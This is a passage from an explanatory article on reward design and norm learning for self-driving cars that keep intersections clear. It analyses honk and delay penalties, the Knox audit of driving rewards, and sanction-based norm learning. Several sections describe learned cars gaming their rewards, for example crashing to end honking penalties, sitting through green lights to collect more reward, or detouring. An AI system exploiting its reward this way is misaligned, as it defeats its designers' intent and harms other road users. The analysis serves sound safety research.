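The car's sensors may detect only the first three vehicles in each crossing lane, because those vehicles hide the rest. In the example with 20 vehicles, the car would see six and count 180 vehicle-seconds instead of 600. The error grows with the queue, because the car would count six vehicles whether 14 or 50 more were hidden behind them. A company could estimate the number of hidden vehicles from records of the usual queue length at that time of day, or from other cars in its fleet waiting in the queue.

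Delay from gridlock is harder to measure because it spreads around the block, may peak after the car has driven away, and is caused by several cars together. In the ring of four full streets described earlier, any one of the four stranded cars could have prevented the standstill by waiting. If the standstill caused 10,000 vehicle-seconds of delay, the formula would attribute all 10,000 to each car, for a total of 40,000.

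The formula can miss a delay when more than one car causes it. Suppose two cars are stranded side by side in the two eastbound lanes. If either had waited, the other would still have blocked the northbound traffic. The formula therefore assigns each car a delay of zero, although together they delay others by 600 vehicle-seconds. This could be common, since Guin and colleagues saw that when one driver entered a full intersection, others tended to follow.

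If both cars belong to the same fleet, the company can compare what happened with what would have happened if both had waited. Sun and colleagues likewise treat all the self-driving cars under their control as one. If the other car has a human driver, though, the self-driving car adds no delay by blocking the intersection too. A car trained only on delay would then have no reason to wait beside a car that was already blocking the road, even though the law still requires it to.

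### Delay the car ought to cause

A car that stops for 8 seconds to let a pedestrian cross, with five drivers behind it, causes 40 vehicle-seconds of delay. Driving on would have delayed the pedestrian by perhaps 8 seconds. Driving on would therefore cause less total delay, but it would still be wrong where the pedestrian has priority.

An engineer could leave out delay from stops required by law or for safety. But the car would then need to know which stops those are, so it couldn't learn the rule from delay alone. The exemption could also make the car too cautious. If delay from stopping for pedestrians isn't counted, the car isn't penalised for stopping for everyone who stands near the kerb.

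Lost time is also a poor measure of danger. If a car stops with its tail over a crosswalk and 15 pedestrians each lose 4 seconds walking round it, the total delay is only 60 person-seconds, but the pedestrians have to step into traffic. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that includes risk as other road users perceive it, and reports that this generally differs from risk as the car perceives it. A similar risk term could penalise blocking the crosswalk even when the total delay is small.

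### Lost time and unfairness

Unlike a honk count, delay doesn't depend on how patient other drivers are. If the car holds up two drivers for the same amount of time, their delay is the same, even if one honks after two seconds and the other sits quietly for thirty. When delay is the measure, the car also gets credit for waiting correctly when the exit is full, even if the driver behind is honking.

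Total delay doesn't measure how people feel about the way they lost the time. Suppose a car drives past a queue of 15 vehicles and squeezes in at the front, delaying each of them by 2 seconds. That comes to 30 vehicle-seconds, a twentieth of the delay from blocking the intersection, but many of those drivers would be furious. The total is also the same whether 20 drivers lose half a minute each or one driver loses ten minutes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest an alternative reward that depends on whoever ends up worst off, which would differ greatly between those two cases.

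Even a car designed to put other people first may not seem considerate to them. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, a 2018 experiment on lane changes, people rated several simulated cars after driving near them. Ratings generally fell as the cars became more selfish, but people gave the lowest rating to the car that optimized only the human's reward. It stayed where it was and made apparently random movements even after the human had changed lanes and left the way clear.

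## Turning honks and delay into a reward

A self-driving car can learn from honks or delay only after someone has written them into its reward function as numbers. The car then maximizes its total reward, regardless of what the designer intended. A penalty for honks can teach it to block intersections more often, and most fixes to the penalty cause other problems.

### A penalty that comes late

The discount applies once per step, so the length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. With steps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a honk that comes twenty seconds after the car enters keeps only about 13% of its weight, as calculated earlier. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Eight used a discount factor of 0.99, or probably did, but their steps ranged from a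 thirtieth of a second in a racing game to two seconds. A penalty twenty seconds away would keep 0.2% of its weight in the racing game and 90% with the two-second steps. Researchers discount mostly because it makes learning easier. Knox and colleagues note that for a drive with a definite end, the undiscounted total is generally considered the right goal.

Even without discounting, the car has to connect the honk with a decision it made 200 steps earlier. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate *Q* of how well each action turns out in each situation. The survey by Li and colleagues gives the correction it makes after every step:

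$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s′* the situation one step later, while η sets how far the estimate moves each time. The correction uses estimates from only one step ahead. The first time the car is stranded, the honk lowers the estimate for the step when it sounds. The second time, the estimate for the step before that falls too. If every stranding were identical and the car learned from each one once, the estimate at the stop line wouldn't change until about the two-hundredth stranding. In practice, programs replay recorded experience many times, so they need far fewer strandings.

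A designer can also make "enter" a single long action that lasts until the outcome is known, since the car can rarely reverse that decision. The honk is then only one step away and keeps 99% of its weight. "Wait" can remain a short action, so that the car can check the intersection again after a second or two. This lets the honk influence the decision at the stop line, but it doesn't help if honks are the wrong signal to learn from.

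### Fewer honks, more blocking

Suppose that drivers honk at the car in 60% of the cases when it is stranded. When it correctly waits at a green light because the exit is full, drivers behind it honk in 50% of cases. (Both figures are invented.) The car loses one point if anyone honks, and nothing else counts. With *p* as the chance of getting stranded, it should enter whenever

$$0.6\,p < 0.5 \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 0.83$$

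Counting everyone's delay gave a threshold of 0.07. The car that counts honks will enter even when it estimates an 80% chance of blocking the cross street.

Suppose a car reaches 1,000 green lights where the exit is full, and entering carries a 40% chance of being stranded each time. If the car always waits, it draws honks at 500 of them and causes 40,000 vehicle-seconds of delay, using the earlier figure of 40 per wait. If it always enters, it is stranded 400 times and draws honks at only 240 lights, about half as many, but it causes 240,000 vehicle-seconds of delay, six times as much.

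Raising the penalty for honks doesn't help, because it also increases the penalty for honks from behind. Adding honks to a reward that already counts delay makes it worse. If a honk is penalized as much as 100 vehicle-seconds of delay, the threshold rises from 0.07 to 0.14. At 1,000 vehicle-seconds, it rises to 0.45.

Discounting can remove the threshold altogether. Suppose the honk from behind comes after five seconds. With tenth-second steps, that honk keeps 61% of its weight, while the later honk at the stranded car keeps 13%. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 0.30 points, while entering has a penalty of 0.08 even if the car is certain to be stranded.

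The result also depends on how patient the local drivers are. If only 5% honked at a waiting car, the threshold would be 0.08, almost the same as for delay. An engineer who tested the reward there might conclude that it worked, then send the cars to a city where 80% honk and see them enter the intersection every time.

### Detours, escapes and staying put

A car that chooses its own route could learn to avoid busy streets. Suppose the reward penalizes each honk as much as five minutes of driving, and the direct route crosses twelve busy intersections with an average of 0.1 honks at each. The car would then accept a detour of up to six minutes through residential streets to avoid an average of 1.2 honks. The car can't learn this if a separate navigation program picks the route.

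A penalty for every second of honking gives a stranded car an incentive to get away. It could turn into the wrong street or push forward onto the far crosswalk to try to stop the honking. In training, it could even learn to crash. If a collision subtracts 10 points and ends the run, and each second of honking subtracts 1 point, a car facing another 15 seconds of honking would score better by hitting something.

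A car could also learn never to enter the intersection if it were penalised for being stranded there but not rewarded for getting across. The penalty-only rewards in *DriveMind* similarly favour standing still.

Rewarding good behaviour at every step can also teach a car to stay at the line. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Roach, a popular reward function that rewards the car at each step for driving at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. In the paper's simulator, CARLA, traffic lights are red most of the time, so some cars learned to sit through the short green and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights. At an intersection with a full exit, a car that had learned to sit through greens would appear to be waiting correctly.

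### An audit of nineteen papers

Knox and colleagues reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers and proposed eight checks a designer can make before training. The table applies them to a reward that subtracts one point per honk. A reward that fails any of the top four is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Minus one point per honk |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of a result | Honks stand in for the harm of blocking |
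| Preference order | Two drives that people would rank the other way | Blocking a street beats waiting if *p* is 0.5 |
| Risk tolerance | More risk than people would accept | Accepts an 83% chance of stranding |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the score | Detours, fleeing |
| Missing attributes | Results that don't count at all | Silent drivers, pedestrians |
| Redundant attributes | Results that count twice | A delayed driver who honks, if delay counts too |
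| Trial and error | Numbers tuned until a test car drives well | A penalty tuned in a quiet town |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as step length | Nobody can tell if a late honk counts for 13% or 90% |

*Shaping* means adding rewards for behaviour that should lead to good results, to make learning faster. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or for overtaking. These added rewards can conflict with good driving. Li and Czarnecki's reward penalised a car for delay in entering an intersection when it had the right of way at a stop sign. Another, by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, ended the run with a penalty if the car stood still when it was neither behind an obstacle nor at a red light. When a car correctly waits at a green light for space beyond the intersection, the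 nearest stopped vehicle may be thirty metres away. Unless the program counts that vehicle as an obstacle, it penalises the car for waiting.

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten papers they studied closely, and in seven of them the drive that ended in a crash scored higher. The reward in one of the seven, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, gave up to 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at a good speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second at a good speed could offset the penalty for a crash.

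The other two rewards ranked the crash below staying parked but still accepted too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues found the chance of success, *q*, at which setting off and staying parked score the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

*G* is the total reward for each outcome, without discounting. Isele and colleagues used one of the two rewards. At their intersections with a clear view, where each attempt had a 20-second limit, a car that stays put loses 1 point. A five-second crossing earns 0.75, and a crash halfway across loses about 10.1, so the car would do better to go even if it had a 16% chance of crashing. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score better than staying put for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

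These small penalties are useful early in training, when the car crashes often and a realistic crash penalty could teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that grows to its proper size as the car improves. A designer could handle the penalty for being stranded the same way.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same problems three years later. Most of the reward functions they reviewed added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. None changed with the driving situation. The traffic rules they list cover lanes, speed limits, following distance and right of way, but not whether there is space to exit an intersection. The only established way they found to validate a reward function was Knox and colleagues'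 checks, which they thought impractical to do by hand for something as complex as driving.

### Counting only some of the honks

Honks from the side usually come from drivers the car is blocking. If the reward were changed to penalise only those honks, the car would receive no penalty for waiting at the line, however long it waited, so it would have no reason to enter if doing so carried even the smallest risk.

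Microphone errors could hide this problem. Suppose all the honks at a stranded car come from the side, and the microphones confuse side and back in one honk out of ten. The car then detects a side honk 5% of the time when it waits and 54% of the time when it is stranded. The threshold is 0.05/0.54, or about 0.09, which is nearly right but only by accident. Better microphones would make the car more timid.

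The designer therefore has to add a penalty for waiting, such as the delay to the drivers behind. Suppose the penalty for each honk from the side equals 1,000 vehicle-seconds of delay. Only 60% of strandings draw a honk, so the average penalty for being stranded is 600. If the penalty for waiting is 40, the car should wait when its chance of being stranded is above 0.07, the same threshold as before. In a city where only 30% of strandings draw a honk, the threshold would rise to 0.13, so the car would more often block people who honk less.

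The car could also sort honks by its own position when it detects them, without having to locate the sound. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest *reward machines*, which divide a task into stages and give each its own reward function. Honks could count while the car is inside the intersection but not while it is behind the stop line. The reward would still need a penalty for waiting, and a car inside the intersection would still lose points for honks meant for someone else.

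### An early warning

Another repair addresses the twenty-second gap. *Potential-based shaping* gives the car a hint at the stop line without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each situation a number, its potential Φ, and adds an extra reward at every step:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose Φ is −10 while the car is inside the intersection without space to exit, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the car loses 9.9 points when it enters without that space. It then gains 0.1 for each step it stays there, and 10 when it leaves or the space opens. After discounting, these gains always add up to 9.9, whether the car is there for two seconds or two minutes.

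The immediate penalty helps the car learn sooner that entering may lead to trouble, and the refund ensures that entering is not penalized in itself. Without the refund, the car would lose 9.9 points every time it followed a slow but steady queue, even if it never had to stop. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none discussed such a guarantee.

The same guarantee means that shaping can't correct a bad goal. If the underlying reward counts honks, the best policy is still to enter whenever *p* is below 0.83. Shaping also doesn't restore the weight that a late honk loses through discounting, because it preserves the best policy for the discounted total. Only a higher discount factor or longer steps can restore that weight.

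### Limits and ranked rules

A designer could set a limit on strandings, such as one per 1,000 crossings, instead of choosing a penalty for them, and have the car find the fastest policy that stays within the limit. In one family of methods that Li and colleagues describe, the training program adjusts the penalty automatically when the car breaks the limit. But the limit applies to the average across all intersections, so a car could meet it by crossing 999 quiet intersections safely and blocking the one outside the railway station every time.

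A stricter method checks each action before the car takes it and replaces any that break a rule. Li and colleagues say this can make driving safer but also more conservative. Under the rule from the earlier calculation, which requires 6.3 metres of exit space before a car enters the intersection, three cars from a slow queue got through a green light instead of eight.

A *rulebook* ranks the rules instead of giving them weights. Abouelazm and colleagues recommended it in 2024 as a basis for better rewards. A designer might put avoiding collisions first, then not getting stranded, then not delaying others, with honks from behind at the bottom. The car compares its options on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if the options tie. Honks from behind could then never justify blocking the cross street, however many there were. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked if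 neither clearly matters more.

If the car followed this ranking strictly, though, it would wait at the line forever. Waiting carries no risk of being stranded, so it ranks above entering even when the risk of entering is one in a million, and the car never compares delays. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn that strict ranking can keep a car stationary for a negligible gain in clearance. They also note that earlier rewards based on rulebooks, including one of their own, still combined everything into a single number before training.

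In their method, the car ranks five goals: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It estimates a separate range of outcomes for each goal and treats two actions as tied on a goal if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. They tested this in simulation at intersections without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, the success rate was 64% and the collision rate 35%, compared with 43% and 54% for a standard method trained on a weighted sum. Halving the tolerance improved the results, so ranking the goals more strictly didn't make these cars freeze. None of the goals concerned the delay to other people.

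At the stop line, a tolerance of 0.07 on the risk of being stranded would give the same threshold as the delay calculation. But it would stay at 0.07 however many people were waiting behind the car, while the calculated threshold rose to 0.2 in the earlier example of a turning car that held up everyone on a single-lane road. To choose a tolerance, the designer still has to decide how much delay justifies how much risk.

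### A reputation for keeping norms

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, keep the ordinary reward but scale it by the car's reputation, *w*, a number between 0 and 1:

$$r' = \begin{cases} w\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ (2-w)\,r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

A car with a perfect reputation gets the ordinary reward. One with a reputation of zero earns nothing for progress, and its penalties are doubled. A serious departure from the norms reduces the car's reputation to zero at once. The reputation then recovers slowly if the car behaves well. In the strictest setting tested, recovery took 45 steps, or about four and a half seconds.

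The method handles laws and social norms differently. Programmers write the legal and safety rules, and the software replaces any action that breaks them with the nearest permitted one. The software learns social norms from recorded driving, and the car may break these, but doing so harms its reputation.

Varys and colleagues tested this at a simulated junction where the car had to give way to a vehicle from the north. The social norm was how fast people drive at each point, but it was based on simulated drivers, who took between 217 and 225 steps to get through. A car with only the legal rules took 150 steps because it accelerated hard to avoid having to stop. A car with only the learned norms took about 160 because it didn't give way. With both, and the strictest setting, the car took about 225 steps, and its driving was statistically indistinguishable from the simulated drivers'. When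 its reputation recovered faster, it took about 200.

For a norm about exit space, the car's reputation would fall as soon as the car entered the intersection, instead of twenty seconds later, which would help with credit assignment. But the reputation depends on either the rules or the learned norms, whichever the car follows less well. Suppose the law makes the car wait when the exit is full, but the recorded drivers always went. The car would wait, but its reputation would fall to zero and the penalty for each second at the line would double. If the car could choose its route, it would have a reason to avoid such intersections.

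Varys and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recognise driving as antisocial if it is legal and appears in the recordings. For example, following a moving queue into an intersection may be legal in New York, so a car trained on drivers who do this could block the cross street and still keep its good reputation.

### Blocking simulated streets

A car that learns by trial and error has to make the mistake to learn from it. If it needed to get stranded 10,000 times on real streets, causing 600 vehicle-seconds of delay each time, it would delay other drivers by a total of nearly 1,700 hours. Training in a simulator uses only computing time. Jaeger and colleagues trained their car on 300 million steps in a week, using one server with eight graphics processors. If each step represents a tenth of a second, that is almost a year of continuous driving.

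A simulator can also measure the delay to every vehicle directly, including those the car can't see. But simulated drivers honk only as a programmer specifies. If the programmer guesses that drivers honk at 50% of waiting cars and 60% of stranded ones, the car will learn a threshold of 0.83 from those guesses, with no data from real drivers. Delay is therefore the better signal for training in simulation.

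### Rewards since the audit

Practice has improved in some respects. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the Roach reward with a much simpler one:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. Each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser fault, such as speeding, and *T* is a penalty for a serious one, such as a collision, which also ends the run. The whole route is worth only 100 points, so the car gains nothing by sitting at lights. With small training batches, this reward scored 21 on a driving benchmark and Roach scored 34. With batches four times as large, it scored 38 and Roach scored 2. Training for the full 300 million steps raised its score to 64.

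A car stranded in an intersection makes no progress along its route, so its reward is already zero and multiplying it by a penalty factor has no effect. To teach a car about exit space, the designer would have to keep the penalty in force until the car was moving again, which Jaeger and colleagues' method allows. Their reward also ranks a crash above staying parked. A car that collides halfway along its route earns 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car earns nothing. They kept the penalty small so that a car that was still learning wouldn't score worse by driving than by staying parked.

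Many newer rewards still resemble those in the audit. Li and colleagues report that current driving rewards are typically weighted sums, and that shaping remains useful in practice despite Knox and colleagues' criticism. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward that adds up terms for distance, speed, position in the lane and how the run ends. A car that enters a full intersection would earn the distance and speed rewards on the way in and receive no penalty for standing there. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* found that studies seldom examine how a reward affects traffic as a whole, so most studies wouldn't measure the queue on the cross street.

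The choice of reward can also affect what the car pays attention to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared three rewards on 50 recorded traffic scenes, using the same network design and training data. The terms in the reward directly influenced how much weight the network gave to different parts of the scene. An engineer could use these weights to check whether a trained car attends to the last vehicle in the exit lane. But attention weights don't reliably show why a network made a decision, so the engineer would still have to test whether the car waits at a green light when the exit is full.

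## Learning the norm behind the sanctions

The car can treat a honk as a label rather than a penalty. The label marks a recorded scene in which somebody disapproved of what a driver did. From enough labels, a program can learn to predict which behaviour draws disapproval, and the car can avoid that behaviour even when nobody honks. It can also learn from honks at other drivers, so it doesn't have to get stranded in an intersection itself to learn that people object.

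Vinitsky and colleagues built a program that learns from sanctions in this way. They explain the idea with honking, but their experiments used characters in two simple computer games, not real or simulated cars.

### A record of honks and silences

The method uses *sanctioning opportunities*, which are moments when one agent could sanction another. For each one, a shared record stores what the first agent saw (the *context*) and whether it sanctioned the other. Dashcams and microphones could upload this information to a database open to every car. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that this could help cars adapt to the driving customs of different cities.

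Each agent uses the record to train its own *classifier*, a neural network that estimates the probability Ψ(*c*) that a context *c* will draw a sanction. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \Big[ z \log \Psi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big) \Big]$$

*M* is the number of opportunities, and *z* is 1 if there was a sanction and 0 if there wasn't. If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of a honk, that opportunity adds 0.11 to the sum if the driver honks and 2.3 if the driver stays silent.

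Agents also get an extra reward for sanctioning as the group does:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent sanctions and } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent sanctions and } \Psi(c) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't sanction} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments β was twice α, so the penalty for a misplaced sanction was twice the reward for a fitting one. This incentive covers only how an agent sanctions others. Agents learn to behave well themselves because others' sanctions lower their total reward, so in these games a sanction is still a penalty as well as a label.

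Copying the extra reward directly into a car would train it to honk at other drivers whenever people usually do. Many of those honks would be illegal in a town under the Vienna Convention. *Metanorms*, the informal rules about how to enforce norms, also vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. An engineer could leave out the extra reward and use the classifier to judge the car's own driving, with a penalty that grows with the predicted disapproval.

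### Berries and pollution

In the first game, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other berries, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent does better if the others do the planting. In the second game, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

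Agents sanction each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points. Agents change colour according to the work they did last, so a single image shows who has been planting what and who has only been eating.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times. In both, groups with the classifier earned more in total than groups using the same learning algorithm without it, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from using the beam differently rather than from punishing less.

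Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the habit persisted. Drivers at an intersection could similarly uphold a custom that none of them would have chosen.

In further runs of the pollution game, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the full record of sanctions. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues object in *Normative Modules* (2024) that real sanctions may not be public, which would leave each learner with few examples. A robotaxi company could at least pool what its own cars hear. If 1,000 cars each recorded five useful honks a week, the company would have 5,000 weekly examples to learn from.

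### The classifier at a full exit

If silence counts as approval, almost everything looks approved. Suppose ten drivers are within horn range of a stranded car for 30 seconds, and each could honk once per second. If they honk three times in total, the raw record contains 3 honks and 297 approvals. A classifier trained on that record would estimate a 1% chance of a honk, far below the 50% threshold for disapproval.

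Vinitsky and colleagues' training procedure avoids this by giving the sanctions as a group the same weight as the silences. A score above 0.5 means a situation is more common among sanctions than among silences. If drivers honk at one in 10,000 opportunities overall, being stranded is about 100 times as common among honks as among silences, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.99.

Correct waiting gets nearly the same score as blocking. Suppose five drivers sit behind a car that waits 12 seconds at a green light because its exit is full, and one of them honks during half of such waits. That is one honk in 120 opportunities, again far above the overall rate, so the score is about 0.99. Both predictions are accurate, because drivers disapprove of both blocking and waiting. The context is what the driver who might honk can see, so the classifier can learn that drivers behind object to waiting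 and drivers to the side object to blocking. But the loss doesn't determine whose objection should count more, so the engineer has to decide that using something else, such as the law or the total delay.

The classifier also has to assess the right moment. Vinitsky and colleagues used a classifier that takes only the image just before a possible sanction as input. At a blocked intersection, that image shows a car standing in the way, twenty seconds after the driver's mistake. They suggest using short video clips instead. An engineer could also trace each honk at a stranded car back to the moment the car crossed the stop line and label that moment. The classifier could then predict disapproval while the car still has time to wait.

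Another difficulty is that once agents stop misbehaving, the record stops gaining examples of misbehaviour, and the classifier may become worse at recognising what the group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training their classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they let training continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly at first and then fell. They suggest that this happened either because of such forgetting or because agents went on punishing at random while they explored, so the classifiers learned to recommend punishing even those who cooperated.

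Forgetting would be less of a problem for a few robotaxis in a large city, because human drivers would still get stranded and honked at. The company could also keep old recordings and mix them into later training. Freezing the classifier has a drawback too, because customs change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on examples of past norms may keep outdated ones alive. If a city began fining drivers for blocking intersections and drivers became less tolerant of it, a frozen classifier would still predict the old tolerance.

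Biased honking produces a biased norm. Jann and Coutts found that drivers in Zurich honked at a blocking car about half as often when a woman was driving it. Suppose a short pause at a green light is 1.5 times as common among honks as among silences when a man is driving, but only 0.75 times as common when a woman is. The classifier would score the man's pause at 0.6 and the woman's at 0.43, so it would classify only his pause as disapproved of. If self-driving cars then honked according to these scores, their honks would enter the record and strengthen the bias. Blanking out the drivers and the makes of their cars before training would help, although the neighbourhood in the background might still be a clue to both.

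When a car stops with its tail over a crosswalk, pedestrians can't honk and drivers who can get past don't need to. The data therefore contains no honking, and the classifier wrongly learns that people approve of stopping there.

### Learning from drivers who wait

A driver who waits at a green light because the exit is full also provides evidence of a norm, without anyone honking. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn from evidence of this kind. A learner assumes that everyone else follows a shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. When someone gives up an advantage for no apparent reason, the learner becomes more confident in any rule that would explain it:

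$$P(\nu \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)$$

Here ν is a possible rule. The learner works out how likely the actions are under that rule by planning what a self-interested agent would do if it also obeyed the rule.

In an example with invented percentages, a car starts with 5% confidence that the rule "don't enter without exit space" holds. If 95% of drivers would wait at a full exit under the rule and only 30% would wait without it, seeing five drivers in a row wait raises the car's confidence to 94%. Seeing a sixth enter lowers it to 54%. Each driver who waits roughly triples the odds that the rule holds, while each one who enters divides them by 14, so one driver entering outweighs two who wait.

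Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard beside a river. A learner watched three experienced agents follow five rules, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty. It had to identify these rules from 68 possibilities. Over 13 runs, it learned most of the real rules within 300 steps. The researchers say methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps. By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only about 32% of the rules it inferred were real.

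The learner inferred rules that didn't exist, partly because some situations never came up. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got very dirty, and the learner inferred that moving while the river was more than 55% dirty was forbidden. A car with no observations of anyone entering an intersection behind a tram might similarly infer that this was forbidden, when in fact no tram had been there during its observations.

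The learner also made errors when rules overlapped, because it assessed each rule separately. These errors would matter more for exit space. A driver who waits with only 3 metres of exit space supports minimums of 5, 7 and 12 metres. After seeing enough such drivers, a car could come to believe all three rules and obey the strictest, waiting until there was room for two cars. To correct this, it would have to see drivers enter with 6 or 7 metres and know how much room they had.

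The learner also missed a real rule because it was hard to follow. One role, the farmer, had to pay the cleaner in apples but had to chase the cleaner to do it. Payment often failed, and the learner counted the failures as evidence against the rule. After 300 steps its confidence in the rule was only 0.4. Keeping an intersection clear is similarly hard, and a driver who tries to but misjudges the queue looks just like one who doesn't care. At the Atlanta crossing where 112 of 130 drivers blocked the intersection, a learner like this would almost certainly conclude that there was no rule.

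That conclusion might be wrong even about the drivers' attitudes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as something agents comply with nearly all the time, so their method can't represent a rule that people often break and still resent others for breaking. Honks could help. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it.

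Sarkar and colleagues start instead from announced rules. Their learner, which uses a language model, joins a group in a fruit-picking game and must learn which of several *institutions*, such as a chief or a court, the group actually obeys. It did this faster than a similar agent without the extra module, and was better at ignoring an institution that the group ignored. On the road, this could help a car decide how seriously drivers take a painted grid. But the Atlanta signs, which made no reliable difference, would count as an authority nobody obeyed. A car that correctly learned that drivers ignore the signs might break the law if it ignored them too.

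### An earlier penalty, and a pointless one

A norm can also make up for a long delay between a mistake and its harm. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), simulated agents gathered berries of 24 colours, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps and reduced the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

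In some groups, poisonous berries were taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could punish it, gaining a net 15 points while the offender lost 35. The penalty could come well before the poison took effect, and agents did better than without the taboo. They could learn to avoid the berry without discovering that it was poisonous.

A stranded car has the same problem with delay, and honking doesn't solve it because drivers honk only once the car is in the way. A classifier trained to recognise a bad entry into the intersection could penalise the car earlier, at the stop line.

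Other groups had a second taboo, against a harmless berry. This "silly rule" helped agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved results in the middle stages of learning, apparently because it gave them more practice at enforcement. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster and colleagues, 2022) is a later version of the work. In the 2020 experiments, the game set the taboos and marked offenders, so the agents, unlike those of Vinitsky and colleagues, did not have to work out the rules from one another's disapproval.

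A robotaxi joins drivers who already know how to honk, so it would gain little from this extra practice. But like the agents, it would have trouble telling the two taboos apart, since both brought the same punishment. If drivers honk just as often at a harmless two-second pause as at a blocked cross street, the car can't learn from the honks alone which one matters. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan got a similar result without any punishment. Three learners that started with no rules and watched one another came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose.

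### When machines change the norm

All these methods assume that there is a norm to learn and that the learner's arrival won't change it much. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, give a reason to doubt the second assumption. They had 150 pairs of people drive toy-sized robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars started at opposite ends of a one-lane road, and each player earned more by reaching the other end sooner. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%. If neither gave way, they crashed and earned nothing for that round.

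Each pair played ten rounds, so the two players could take turns giving way. In some pairs, the cars steered themselves off the road at the last moment if a crash was coming, which changed what a selfish player should do. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points and leaving the road costs 3:

| Your choice | If the other car goes straight | If the other car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 7 | 7 |
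| Go straight, manual steering | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 7 | 10 |

With manual steering, going straight is risky, and two players earn more by taking turns than by both giving way every time. With automatic steering, a player never does worse by going straight than by giving way.

Pairs with manual steering took turns in 5.3% of rounds without messages and in 24.7% when they could send each other "Go ahead" and "Thank you". Pairs with automatic steering never took turns, even when they could send messages. They also used the messages less, in 15.3% of cases compared with 42.3% for manual steering. Automatic braking had no such effect, and pairs with only automatic braking took turns in 32% of rounds when they could send messages.

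The payoffs don't explain everything. In another version, the cars both braked and steered automatically, and players lost more by leaving the steering to the car than by giving way by hand. This made taking turns worthwhile again, yet players did it in only 5.3% of rounds, even with messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering also made people stop seeing the narrow road as a problem they shared.

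The effect seemed to last. Players who could use automatic steering for the first five rounds didn't give way significantly more often after it was switched off. Only 15 pairs played this version, so a moderate recovery could have gone unnoticed.

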